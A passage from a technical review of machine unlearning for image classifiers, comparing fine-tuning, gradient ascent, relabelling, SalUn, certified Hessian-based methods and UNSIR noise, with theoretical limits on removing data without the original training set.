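Fine-tuning therefore depends on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose abilities that their current training data do not exercise. This is unreliable even with the whole retained set. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 3,000 random pictures from a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Because the classes remained, the target accuracy on the removed pictures was the retrained model's 64.21%. Fine-tuning left it at 81.09% and reduced test accuracy to 58.00%, against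 64.49% for the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports a similar weakness for whole classes. When used to remove one CIFAR-100 class, fine-tuning preserved accuracy on the other classes but did little to remove the target.

To check which parts of their method were necessary, Song and colleagues left out its synthetic pictures and fine-tuned the original network on 10% of the retained data, in two phases of one pass each. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The low rate was 0.0004, the same as in the original training, and the high rate was ten times larger. Each cell in the table gives forget accuracy and then retain accuracy, in per cent, after the removal of one class.

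| Learning rate | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.82 / 90.23 | 86.80 / 92.21 | 72.94 / 71.47 |
| Low in both phases | 38.70 / 88.82 | 42.74 / 92.97 | 34.99 / 70.05 |
| High in both phases | 5.68 / 65.01 | 4.30 / 68.36 | 6.37 / 46.03 |
| High, then low | 11.30 / 77.16 | 15.19 / 79.88 | 12.67 / 58.93 |

At the low rate, the CIFAR-10 network kept nearly all its accuracy on the remaining classes but still recognised more than a third of the pictures it was meant to forget. At the high rate, it forgot most of those pictures but lost 25 points of accuracy on the remaining classes. Starting high and finishing low gave a compromise that was poor on both measures.

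The reason is that a small sample controls the network's behaviour only on and around its own pictures. A small change Δθ in the weights alters the scores on a picture x by roughly

f(x; θ + Δθ) − f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ) · Δθ

Training on the sample keeps this change from doing harm on the 4,500 sampled pictures and on others that the network processes similarly. Each picture has ten scores, so the sample constrains 45,000 numbers, while the network has eleven million adjustable weights. Many weight changes therefore leave the sample's scores unchanged but alter the scores on other pictures. The full retained set would constrain ten times as many scores.

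The model forgets trucks only because the sample does not protect them. The other 40,500 retained pictures are protected only to the extent that they resemble pictures in the sample. Larger steps increase the drift for both groups, so the forgetting and the damage have largely the same cause.

Drift probably explains most of the loss at the high rate, since two passes give a network little time to memorise 4,500 pictures. Many more passes would add overfitting. But Song and colleagues report accuracy only for the retained set as a whole, and distinguishing the two effects would require separate figures for the sample and the rest of the set.

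A provider would also have trouble choosing the rate. It has no truck pictures, so it can only measure accuracy on retained pictures that it sets aside. The low rate clearly gives the best accuracy on those, so the provider would choose it and release a network that still recognises 38.70% of the trucks.

### Methods that start from the forgotten pictures

Gradient ascent has a much more specific signal. It runs truck pictures through the network, computes the gradient that would improve the answers, and moves the weights the opposite way. This is hard to control, probably because it tends to start slowly and speed up as it succeeds, and the loss has no upper limit at which it would stop. If the network gives a truck picture a 0.99 probability of being a truck, the gradient on the truck score is only 0.01 in size, but it grows to 0.9 by the time the probability has dropped to 0.1.

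In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried to remove various sets of pictures from small networks trained on CIFAR-10, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most of their runs either changed very little or broke the model. Some runs appeared to forget ten random pictures without much damage, but getting that result in practice would require picking the right learning rate and knowing when to stop. Choosing the best run after seeing the scores, they argue, creates an illusion of unlearning. In Yoo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, gradient ascent had practically no effect. Accuracy on the forget set was 99.47%, practically the same as the original model's training accuracy, while the retrained model scored 92.55%.

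These experiments removed individual pictures. A whole class, such as trucks, has less in common with the retained data than a random handful of pictures does, so gradient ascent may work better on it. But a zero-glance provider can't run ascent because it doesn't have the data to be forgotten. Newatia and colleagues partly get around this with a stored gradient, but it works for only one step because the gradient changes when the weights do. When they removed the digit 8 from a network that reads house numbers, "8" was still the network's most likely answer after the step. They had to reset the weights most closely tied to the digit and then fine-tune on the retained set.

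Random relabelling also uses the truck pictures but gives them wrong labels, such as "frog" or "ship", and trains the network on them in the ordinary way. The gradient on the truck score is now p_truck, so it is largest at the start and fades as the network stops predicting "truck". This makes relabelling easier to control than ascent. The network still has to learn the wrong labels, and this changes weights that it also uses for the other classes. Including retained pictures in the same training run limits the damage to those classes.

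### Choosing which weights to change

Fisher forgetting and SalUn are designed to limit the damage by changing some weights more than others. Fisher forgetting uses the Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. A high value means that small changes to the weight change the predictions a lot. Fisher forgetting adds less noise to weights that matter to the retained classes and more to the others.

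Sources disagree about whether Fisher forgetting needs the forget set. Newatia and colleagues say it does not, while Song and colleagues say it does. Retained images alone can be used to estimate how important a weight is to the retained classes, which favours Newatia and colleagues' view. Even with the whole retained set, the method can greatly reduce accuracy on the retained classes. When Chen and colleagues used it with that set to remove ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy on the others fell from 73.31% to 50.03%.

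SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, computes the gradient of the loss on the forgotten pictures and selects the weights with the largest gradients, by default half of them. It then applies random relabelling to only those weights. It therefore needs the forgotten truck pictures twice, once to choose the weights and again to change them.

Choosing the weights to protect may not take many retained pictures. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of 5,000 random pictures from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each weight by its importance to the forgotten pictures minus its importance to the retained ones, then reset and fine-tuned the highest-scoring 30%. When they measured importance to the retained data on all 35,000 retained pictures, the final model's test accuracy was 1.16 points below the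 retrained model's. When they used a random 5,000 of those pictures, the gap was 0.64 points. But both versions used all 35,000 for fine-tuning, which a few-shot provider could not do.

### Random noise in place of the missing class

Song and colleagues tested gradient ascent, random relabelling, Fisher forgetting and SalUn in the few-shot zero-glance setting. They classed all four as needing the forget set, so they replaced the missing images with random noise. The table lists forget accuracy, then retain accuracy, in per cent, for one removed CIFAR-10 class. The original model's forget accuracy was 85.82 and its retain accuracy was 90.23.

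| Method | 5% of retained data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.00 / 47.21 | 0.00 / 58.43 | 0.00 / 69.38 |
| Gradient ascent | 32.14 / 59.12 | 23.91 / 63.04 | 11.23 / 64.99 |
| Random relabelling | 35.32 / 72.45 | 25.18 / 73.88 | 18.01 / 75.91 |
| Fisher forgetting | 40.73 / 62.34 | 32.15 / 63.45 | 26.09 / 69.56 |
| SalUn | 27.92 / 70.12 | 11.41 / 73.65 | 8.36 / 77.43 |

None of the four methods removed the class completely, and all of them badly reduced accuracy on the other classes. With 5% of the retained data, the network still recognised 32.14% of the pictures it was meant to forget after gradient ascent, and its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 59.12%.

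Noise is a poor substitute for truck images because it doesn't activate the features the network uses to recognise trucks. Gradient ascent on noise still has some effect on real trucks, since it changes the truck class's bias term, which affects the truck score for every image, but most of the network's ability to detect wheels and cargo beds can survive. Random relabelling trains the network to classify noise as other classes, such as frog or ship. SalUn may also select the wrong weights, because those that respond most strongly to noise need not be the ones that recognise trucks.

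The runs on retained data alone suggest that the noise contributed nothing useful. With a 10% sample, fine-tuning at the high rate and then the low one gave 11.30% forget accuracy and 77.16% retain accuracy. Both figures are better than any of the four methods achieved with the same amount of retained data plus noise. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Song and colleagues took the older methods' settings from the original publications, which used real pictures. Still, it makes it hard to credit the noise with the forgetting that did occur. Forget accuracy also fell steadily as the retained sample grew, as one would expect if the retained pictures caused most of the forgetting.

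The table therefore shows that these methods do not fit the setting, but it is weak evidence of how well they work with the data they were designed for. With full access, SalUn came close to retraining when Yoo and colleagues tested it on removing 3,000 random pictures from CIFAR-10. It scored 94.36% on the forgotten pictures and 91.46% on the test set, compared with 92.55% and 92.13% for the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* reports that SalUn, also with full access, brought accuracy on a removed CIFAR-100 class very low but noticeably harmed the retained classes, particularly the four from the same broader category.

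### Keeping the forget set but losing the retained set

Song and colleagues withheld the forget set and most of the retained set at once, so we cannot tell from their table how much each omission affected the results. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that researchers should compare methods separately with and without retained data, and expresses hope that this will become the norm. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for four methods, all with full access to the forget set. Each cell below gives accuracy on test pictures from the remaining classes, first with the retained set and then without it. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and FaceScrub contains faces.

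| Method | SVHN, 1 class removed | SVHN, 3 classes | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | FaceScrub, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.52 | 95.39 | 83.80 | 73.31 | 96.17 |
| Random relabelling | 95.97 → 80.41 | 96.67 → 52.38 | 87.60 → 80.69 | 74.68 → 66.63 | 74.69 → 78.72 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.15 → 57.02 | 95.06 → 32.43 | 88.29 → 76.89 | 75.15 → 66.01 | 65.59 → 79.09 |
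| Bad Teacher | 96.01 → 78.22 | 92.96 → 18.48 | 85.51 → 68.54 | 71.94 → 24.69 | 87.51 → 74.60 |
| SalUn | 95.85 → 80.38 | 96.48 → 52.48 | 87.51 → 80.77 | 74.68 → 67.82 | 85.20 → 77.50 |

Chen and colleagues call the first method "FT", for fine-tuning, but it also trains on randomly relabelled pictures from the forget set. Without retained data, it trains only on the relabelled pictures, and they report the same SVHN figures elsewhere in the paper as "random labelling". The drop from 95.97 to 80.41% therefore doesn't show how fine-tuning on retained data alone performs.

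On SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, every method lost accuracy without the retained set. On SVHN, accuracy fell much further with three classes removed than with one. Bad Teacher dropped to 18.48% with three removed, close to the 14% expected from guessing among the seven remaining digits. Gradient ascent was also very erratic, averaging 57.02% over three runs with one SVHN class removed, with a reported spread of 34.14 points. That spread is consistent with runs that either change the model little or break it.

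FaceScrub is an exception, because relabelling and gradient ascent did better there without the retained set than with it. Even with it, both were far below the original model's 96.17%, so having the data is evidently not enough if the method uses them badly.

In these tests, all four methods still forgot without retained data, with forget accuracy below 10% on every dataset. Song and colleagues' noise-fed versions left it between 28 and 41% with a 5% sample. The numbers are not directly comparable because the models, datasets and test pictures differ, but the direction of the difference is plausible. Losing the forget set mostly makes forgetting incomplete, while losing the retained set mostly causes over-unlearning. A few-shot zero-glance provider faces both problems, although its small retained sample gives it some protection against over-unlearning.

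In *FaLW*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the over-unlearning occurs because a procedure with access only to the forget set has no natural stopping point. A model retrained without one withdrawn cat picture would probably still recognise it as a cat, so the correct probability for "cat" after unlearning might be 0.8. Random relabelling keeps pushing the probability towards zero, and nothing in the forget set indicates that it should stop at 0.8. Yu and colleagues call this over-forgetting, which they define as a probability that falls below the retrained model's by more than some small tolerance.

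They present this as a proposition with a proof, but they establish only a tendency. They derive the gradient for relabelling, observe that it always pushes the true class down, and extend the conclusion to other gradient-based methods by analogy. Even retained data do not fully prevent over-forgetting. In Yoo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, relabelling with full access reduced accuracy on the removed pictures to 48.70%, compared with 76.15% for the retrained model.

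The argument does not apply directly to class unlearning, where the right target for forget accuracy is zero. A provider with only the truck data can stop once forget accuracy reaches zero, but it still can't tell how much accuracy the other nine classes have lost by then.

For individual pictures, Yu and colleagues estimate the right stopping point from other pictures of the same class that the model has never trained on. If the model is much more confident about a picture being forgotten than about those unseen ones, their method increases the picture's weight in the loss. If it is much less confident, the weight falls towards zero and the forgetting stops. They acknowledge that the need for this extra data is the method's main limitation. Radić and colleagues also prove that different training sets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion, so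 even a good stopping rule would not be enough in every case.

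## What a trained model does not record about its data

A very simple learner takes labelled points on a number line, with every negative point to the left of every positive one, and returns the smallest positive point as a threshold. It returns 3 whether the positive points are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9.

Now someone asks to delete the point 3. Retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. A procedure that has only the trained model and the deleted point receives the same input both times, so it must give the same answer, or the same random mixture of answers, which can't be right in both cases. More computation wouldn't help, because the learner discarded the second-smallest point during training.

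### A limit on forget-only unlearning

Radić and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about forget-only unlearning, in which the procedure U receives the trained model A(D) and the forget set D_f, and nothing else. They measure success by Rényi divergence, one way of expressing how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q and a chosen order α > 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

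The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if P can produce an outcome that Q cannot. Let d_α be the larger of D_α(P‖Q) and D_α(Q‖P). Then A and U satisfy (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if, for every training set and every forget set of at most m examples,

d_α( U(A(D), D_f), U(A(D_r), ∅) ) ≤ ε

The second argument is the retrained model after U has processed an empty deletion request. U can add the same noise on both sides, so A can be deterministic, like the threshold learner.

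A procedure that ignores its input and always draws from the same distribution satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Radić and colleagues therefore add a utility condition, which requires U to return a model close to the one it received when the request is empty. The probability that U then moves the model by more than a distance r must be at most Γ(r), where Γ is a fixed, non-increasing function.

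Shared-deletion examples make unlearning hard. A shared-deletion example consists of N training sets that all contain D_f and produce the same trained model, but retraining without D_f gives models that are at least Δ apart. The sets {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9} form one with N = 2 and Δ = 3. The full definition also covers random learners, whose trained models need only have similar distributions.

If a deterministic learner has a shared-deletion example, then for any r below Δ/2 with u = Γ(r) strictly between 0 and 1, and with γ = (α − 1)/α,

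ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u)

ε ≥ (1/γ) log((N − 1)/N) − log u

The N training sets give the same model, so U has the same output distribution T for all of them. The balls of radius r around the retrained models do not overlap, since r is less than half the distance between any two centres. By the utility condition, an empty request leaves each retrained model inside its own ball with probability at least 1 − u. A small ε would then require T to put a lot of probability in every ball, but the probabilities of non-overlapping balls add up to at most one.

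A number makes this concrete. Take α = 2, and suppose that on an empty request U stays within a distance of 1 from its input 99% of the time. In the threshold example, the balls surround 5 and 8. T must miss at least one of them at least half the time, although the corresponding reference misses it at most 1% of the time. Rényi divergence limits how much likelier any event E can be under one distribution than under the other:

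P(E) ≤ e^(γε) Q(E)^γ

Substituting 0.5 and 0.01 gives ε ≥ 2 log 5, about 3.2. If U stays within that distance 99.99% of the time, ε must be at least 7.8. So the more reliably U leaves a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, the weaker its guarantee has to be.

No such bound can hold for every learner, because one that stored a copy of its training data inside the model could recover D_r and retrain. But Radić and colleagues find shared-deletion examples for several standard learners, including the hard-margin support vector machine, which returns the shortest vector w that satisfies y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point x with label y = ±1.

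Suppose two training sets both contain the point (0.1, 0), labelled positive, which is later deleted. The first set also contains (0.1, 0.1) as a positive and (−0.1, −0.1) as a negative. The second instead contains (0.1, −0.1) as a positive and (−0.1, 0.1) as a negative. Training on either set gives w = (10, 0). After the deletion, the first set gives (5, 5) and the second gives (5, −5), which are 10 apart. Scaling all the points toward the origin makes this distance arbitrarily large. So with Gaussian noise of fixed size, no finite ε works for every training set, even when only one point is deleted.

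Part of that result comes from measuring the length of w, which doesn't affect classification. If the learner returns only the direction of w, the gap is fixed at √2 and the bound stays finite. The ambiguity is still serious, because the two retrained boundaries are at right angles.

A more general result covers any learner that minimises training errors, provided that some fixed number τ of labelled examples is enough to single out any rule it might return. The construction fills the forget set with τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out one rule, and retains at most τ examples that single out another. The learner returns the first rule when trained on all the data, and the second when trained only on the retained data. This proves that hard cases exist, but the construction is very unlike removing one class in ten, where the retained examples are the large majority.

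Unlearning can also go wrong when models trained on the same data differ. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two ridge-regression models trained on the same data in different orders. If both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, the gap between them grows exponentially with the number of steps, so eventually they cannot both be close to a single retrained model.

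### How much the model would have to remember

If forget-only unlearning works for some learner, its models must contain the information needed to produce the right answer after each possible deletion. Radić and colleagues measure this information by the mutual information I(A(D); D), the number of bits the model contains about its training set.

The threshold learner's data lie on a line of N positions divided into n equal bins, with one point at a random position in each bin. The leftmost m − 1 points are negative and the rest are positive. The trained model is the position of the first positive point within its bin, which takes log₂(N/n) bits.

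They then consider m possible requests, each for m points. The i-th request removes the first i positives and makes up the number with negatives, so the correct threshold becomes the next positive point along. These m answers are independent of one another, and the model has to supply all of them because it cannot anticipate which request will come. As long as n is at least 2m,

I(A(D); D) ≥ m [ log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β) ]

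Here β is the maximum allowed probability that U returns the wrong threshold, and h(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability β.

With 1,000 points and 1,024 positions per bin, ordinary training keeps 10 bits. Exact unlearning of up to 50 points requires 500 bits, and tolerating a wrong answer 10% of the time only reduces this to about 427. Unlearning up to 500 points requires 5,000 bits, half the information in the training set. A single threshold cannot hold that many bits, so the learner would have to output more than a threshold.

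Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, gives an even sharper contrast. Suppose each input only names a category, and the labels are +1 or −1. The fitted coefficient for a category is then the sum of its labels divided by its number of examples plus λ. If a category has equally many of each label, the coefficient is zero however many examples there are. But when one positive example is deleted, the coefficient should change to

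−1 / (k − 1 + λ)

where k is the original number of examples. With λ = 1, this is −1/2 for two examples, −1/4 for four and −1/6 for six. The original model contains only zeros and gives no hint of k. In the construction by Radić and colleagues, exact unlearning of single examples requires about 0.2 bits per training example, and the ordinary model carries none.

### Adding a small retained sample

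The theorem does not cover the few-shot zero-glance setting, which allows a sample of the retained data. The extension of the threshold example below illustrates this setting but is not part of the theorem.

Suppose the procedure also receives a sample of the retained points and has to decide between {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. A sample that contains 5 or 8 settles the answer, but one that contains only 9 does not. A 5% random sample includes the deciding point about one time in twenty.

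A sample that lacks the deciding point may still give a good approximation of the threshold. The smallest positive in a 5% sample is on average the twentieth-smallest of the retained positives. If thousands of points are packed closely, the twentieth will be near the first, and the threshold will be only slightly wrong. It will be badly wrong if the first point is isolated.

The sample is much more useful for ridge regression, which needs only a count. Categories with 2,000 and 6,000 examples would contribute about 100 and 300 to a 5% sample, which is enough to tell them apart. A small sample gives good estimates of averages and proportions but tends to miss the individual points that determine a boundary. How a deep network should change after a deletion probably depends on both kinds of information.

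### Whole classes, unseen forget sets and large networks

Radić and colleagues require U to handle any request up to a given size. Class unlearning involves far fewer possible requests, and they may be easier to handle. If all the positives are deleted from {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}, the learner returns the same default in both cases, so the ambiguity disappears. None of the examples above removes exactly one whole class, so they don't show whether this problem must arise for a classifier that has lost its truck data.

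The theorem also gives U the forget set. Removing it cannot make unlearning easier, so wherever forget-only unlearning of a class is impossible, it is also impossible with just the weights and the class's name. Some cases that the forget set would resolve also become ambiguous. Suppose cats, trucks and ships lie in that order along a line, and a learner puts each boundary midway between the nearest points of neighbouring classes. The boundaries are at 3 and 7. If the trucks run from 4 to 6, the nearest cat is at 2 and the nearest ship at 8, so removing the trucks should leave a boundary at 5. If there is a single truck at 6, the nearest cat is at 0 and the nearest ship is still at 8, so the boundary should be at 4. The positions of the nearest cat and ship can be worked out from the boundaries and the truck data, but not from the boundaries and the name "truck" alone.

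A few-shot zero-glance procedure therefore has less information about the removed class than a forget-only procedure does, and more about the other classes. The lower bounds don't directly apply to it.

Large networks might avoid the problem by memorising more than they need for classification. The eleven million weights of a ResNet-18 can store roughly 350 million bits at ordinary precision, compared with ten bits for the threshold learner. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning procedure could use what such networks memorise. Designing a model to memorise more could also expose more about everyone in the training set to an attacker.

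The bounds also depend on requiring unlearning to match retraining. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) points out that this standard protects against an attacker who can recover both the unlearned model and all the remaining training data. A provider facing weaker attackers might accept a weaker standard, which could require less information.

### Storing a summary instead of the data

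A provider that plans ahead could keep a summary of the data outside the model, and for some learners a tiny summary is enough. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that is the mean of n numbers. Deleting m of them means subtracting their sum from the total and dividing by n − m. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and deleting the 9 gives (15 − 9)/2 = 3, exactly what retraining would give.

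Their general method is for convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. After training, the provider stores the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives that describes its curvature around the trained weights. When a deletion request arrives, the procedure subtracts the forget set's share of the curvature and takes one Newton step, which uses curvature and gradient together to jump to the approximate new minimum:

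w = w* + (1/(n − m)) H_r⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z; w*), summed over the forgotten examples z

Here w* is the original model and H_r is the Hessian of the retained data. The procedure then adds enough Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error. In the ridge example above, the stored Hessian contains the missing counts, and the Newton step gives the retrained coefficient exactly.

The table has d² entries for a model with d weights, however large the training set is. That is a manageable 26 million or so entries for the 5,130 parameters of a ten-class ResNet-18 head, but it would be about 120 trillion for the whole network. The bound on the error of the Newton step also grows with (m/n)², so it is 25 million times as large for 5,000 truck pictures as for one picture.

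Sekhari and colleagues proved that such a method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) examples before test performance drops noticeably. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later showed that this number need not shrink as the model's dimension d grows.

How much a provider needs to store also depends on which of several equally good models the learner chooses. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a threshold learner that works by binary search and stores the number of training errors at each step. On positions 1 to 14, where everything above the threshold counts as positive, it tries 7, then 3, then 1. The errors are 2, 1 and 0 for the positive examples {3, 5, 9}, and 1, 1 and 0 for {3, 8, 9}. Both searches end at 1, but the stored counts differ. After the point 3 is deleted, subtracting its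 errors from the counts shows that the first search should have stopped at 3 and the second at 7, the same thresholds that retraining would give.

This method needs only about log |X| · log n bits for |X| possible positions. It works because deletions can only make the search stop earlier, provided some threshold fits all the original data. If the labels may be noisy, Ghazi and colleagues prove that the storage must grow in proportion to the smaller of n and |X|. They get around that limit by giving each person a small "ticket" to hand back with a deletion request, so the provider stores little.

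In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) study how much must be stored just to tell whether any rule in a given class still fits the remaining data. Their lower bound is the smaller of n, the number of training examples, and the class's eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. Some classes that are very easy to learn still require storage proportional to n.

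Limiting the number of deletions to k reduces the storage needed when k is small. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, storage then grows roughly as d^k. With 512 features and two deletions, d^k is about 260,000, but with 5,000 deletions, keeping the pictures would take far less storage. The bounds of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues depend on the class of rules, while those of Radić and colleagues depend on the particular learner and cover only what is stored inside the model.

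### Certified unlearning with a surrogate dataset

A provider that has stored neither the data nor a summary may still have similar data from elsewhere. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use such a surrogate dataset to estimate the missing Hessian. They subtract the forget set's contribution, take the same Newton step and add noise. If the true retrained model is no further than Δ from the result, noise with standard deviation

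σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

gives an (ε, δ) guarantee of the kind defined for full-access unlearning.

Δ includes the error of the Newton step and a penalty for using the wrong data. When the surrogate is as large as the original training set, this penalty is

2mnβ · TV · ‖∇L(D_f)‖ / (nμ − mβ)²

where μ and β are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss. TV is the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A poor surrogate does not invalidate the guarantee, but it requires more noise and so a less accurate model.

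The guarantee requires the loss to be strongly convex, with curvature at least μ > 0 everywhere, which is false for an ordinary deep network. It also requires the provider to know TV or an upper limit on it, although the provider no longer has the original data. Basaran and colleagues estimate TV from the trained model and the surrogate, and they acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. They also tune the curvature constants in their experiments, so the certificates there are approximate. The procedure also reads the forget set, which the zero-glance constraint forbids.

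One of their experiments does remove a whole class from CIFAR-10, using a linear approximation to a pretrained network, which makes the loss convex. With statistics from the surrogate data, forget accuracy was 5.1% and retain accuracy 93.5%, compared with 4.2% and 93.2% with statistics from the source data. But the surrogate was a part of CIFAR-10 with a similar mix of classes, so it was close to an ideal substitute.

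A retained sample can serve as the surrogate only if it contains at least mβ/μ examples, the minimum the theorem requires. Since β is never smaller than μ, removing 5,000 trucks requires at least 5,000 surrogate pictures, more than a 5% or 10% sample contains. A 20% sample is large enough only if β is at most 1.8 times μ.

In principle, a provider could avoid the subtraction by estimating both the curvature and the gradient of the retained data directly from the sample. That version of the Newton step would not need the forget set. Basaran and colleagues do not analyse it, and to guarantee unlearning, the provider would have to add enough noise to cover the sampling error in both estimates.

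## Overwriting a class with error-maximising noise

A provider without any truck pictures can still generate images, label them "truck" and train the network on them. Random noise achieved little in Song and colleagues' tests of older methods. In 2021, Tarun and colleagues proposed UNSIR (Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair), which computes the noise instead of drawing it at random. It finds noise that the trained network gives a very low probability of being a truck, then trains the network to label that noise "truck".

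UNSIR was the first zero-glance method, and later methods build on it. Song and colleagues fine-tune their network in two phases similar to UNSIR's. *Jellyfish* (2026), a paper on unlearning in models trained across many devices, describes EMMN as an extension of UNSIR for providers with no original data.

### Making the noise

The provider first freezes the network's weights at θ_0. It then fills a batch of images N with random numbers from a normal distribution and adjusts the pixels to minimise

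−ℓ(y_f, f(N; θ_0)) + λ‖N‖

Here y_f is the label to be forgotten, ‖N‖ measures the size of the pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that size. Minimising the first term raises the loss, so the optimisation produces images to which the network assigns almost no probability of being trucks. To forget several classes, the provider makes a separate batch of noise for each.

Tarun and colleagues call the resulting noise patterns anti-samples. Ordinary training made the loss on trucks small, so they looked for patterns that make it large, hoping that training on these would damage what the network had learned about trucks. This is more an intuition than an argument, because an image can fail to look like a truck in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with trucks.

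Larger pixel values usually produce larger scores, so without the penalty an optimiser could keep raising the loss by making the pixels more extreme. Tarun and colleagues warn that a network trained on such noise would learn to associate high pixel values with the forgotten class. Real photographs have pixels within a fixed range, so learning this association might hardly affect how the network classifies real trucks.

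The penalty made less difference in practice than this suggests. With λ = 0, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still ended with a forget accuracy of zero, and its retain accuracy was 67.03%, compared with 71.06% at the usual λ = 0.1. But λ = 1 gave only 68.34%, so part of the difference may be chance. Tarun and colleagues also optimised the noise for only 40 steps, which may be too few for the pixels to become extreme.

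### Impair and repair

In the impair step, the provider mixes the noise, labelled "truck", with the retained sample and trains the network for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a high learning rate. In the repair step, the provider trains it for another epoch on the retained sample alone, usually at a lower rate. Both steps use ordinary training, so the gradient from the noise shrinks as the network learns the label, as also happens in random relabelling.

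For CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues made 20 copies of one batch of noise and used 1,000 real images from each retained class. Their batch size was 256, so the copies contain 5,120 noise images, about as many as the 5,000 real images they replace. Removing one class takes 56 weight updates in the impair step, at a learning rate of 0.02, and 36 in the repair step, at a learning rate of 0.01. The whole procedure took less than four seconds on one graphics processor, while Fisher forgetting took more than two hours.

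### One training step on the classifier head

The gradient of the loss shows what the noise does to the head. Let h̃ be the feature vector of a noise image and p the probability the network gives it of being a truck. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, write out the general gradients for a class's row of weights and its constant. Applied to noise labelled "truck", they give the following step at learning rate η:

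w_truck ← w_truck + η(1 − p) h̃

b_truck ← b_truck + η(1 − p)

The row for trucks moves towards the feature vector of the noise. Maximising the error first helps because the factor 1 − p is close to 1 for error-maximising noise and close to zero for an image that the network already classifies as a truck.

This illustrative example does not come from either paper. Suppose a feature vector has only two entries, one for wheels and one for speckle. A real truck has the features (2, 0) and the noise has (0, 2). The truck row is (3, 0) with a constant of 0, so the truck score is 6 for the real truck and 0 for the noise. With p = 0.01 and an unrealistically high learning rate of 0.5, one step on the noise changes the row to (3, 0.99) and the constant to 0.495, which raises the truck score for the noise to about 2.5.

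But the real truck's score has also risen, to about 6.5, because the constant applies to every picture. In a standard ResNet-18, no entry in a feature vector is negative, so a head update from noise labelled "truck" cannot lower a real truck's score. On its own, the noise makes the network more likely to predict "truck".

Training on the retained pictures then lowers the truck score again. Suppose the next picture is a car with features (1.5, 0), and the network gives it a 40% chance of being a truck and a 60% chance of being a car. Training on it subtracts 0.2 times its features from the truck row and 0.2 from the constant. The row becomes (2.7, 0.99) and the constant 0.295. The real truck's score is now about 5.7, lower than at the start, while the noise still scores about 2.3. The same step adds 0.8 to the real truck's car score. If this continues over many updates, the network can end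 up classifying speckle as "truck" and real trucks as cars.

The example changes only the head. The real truck still has the features (2, 0), so a new head could learn to recognise the truck from those features. In UNSIR, the gradient also reaches the feature extractor, but none of the training images is a real truck, so nothing in the data requires the extractor to treat real trucks differently. Training on the car pictures even pushes the extractor to keep detecting wheels.

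For a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Tarun and colleagues set the impair step's learning rate to 0.01 for the last layer and 0.0001 for all other layers, which probably concentrated the change in the head. Changing the head alone can reduce forget accuracy to zero, as Zheng and colleagues showed by subtracting a number from the removed class's bias. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that the features could still largely distinguish the removed class after UNSIR.

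### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

When Tarun and colleagues used UNSIR to remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, forget accuracy fell from 81.01% to 0% and retain accuracy from 77.86% to 71.06%, averaged over three runs. They also tested two of the older methods with more data. Fine-tuning on the retained set left forget accuracy at 24.55%, and gradient ascent on the forget set left it at 7.44% while reducing retain accuracy to 66.67%. UNSIR removed the class more completely than either method, without using the forget set and with only a fifth of the retained set.

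Forget accuracy was also zero after removing two, four or seven classes. The table shows retain accuracy for the same experiments, in per cent.

| Classes removed | Original model | Retrained model | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.86 | 78.32 | 71.06 |
| 2 | 78.00 | 79.15 | 73.61 |
| 4 | 81.42 | 85.88 | 76.63 |
| 7 | 79.36 | 91.39 | 82.86 |

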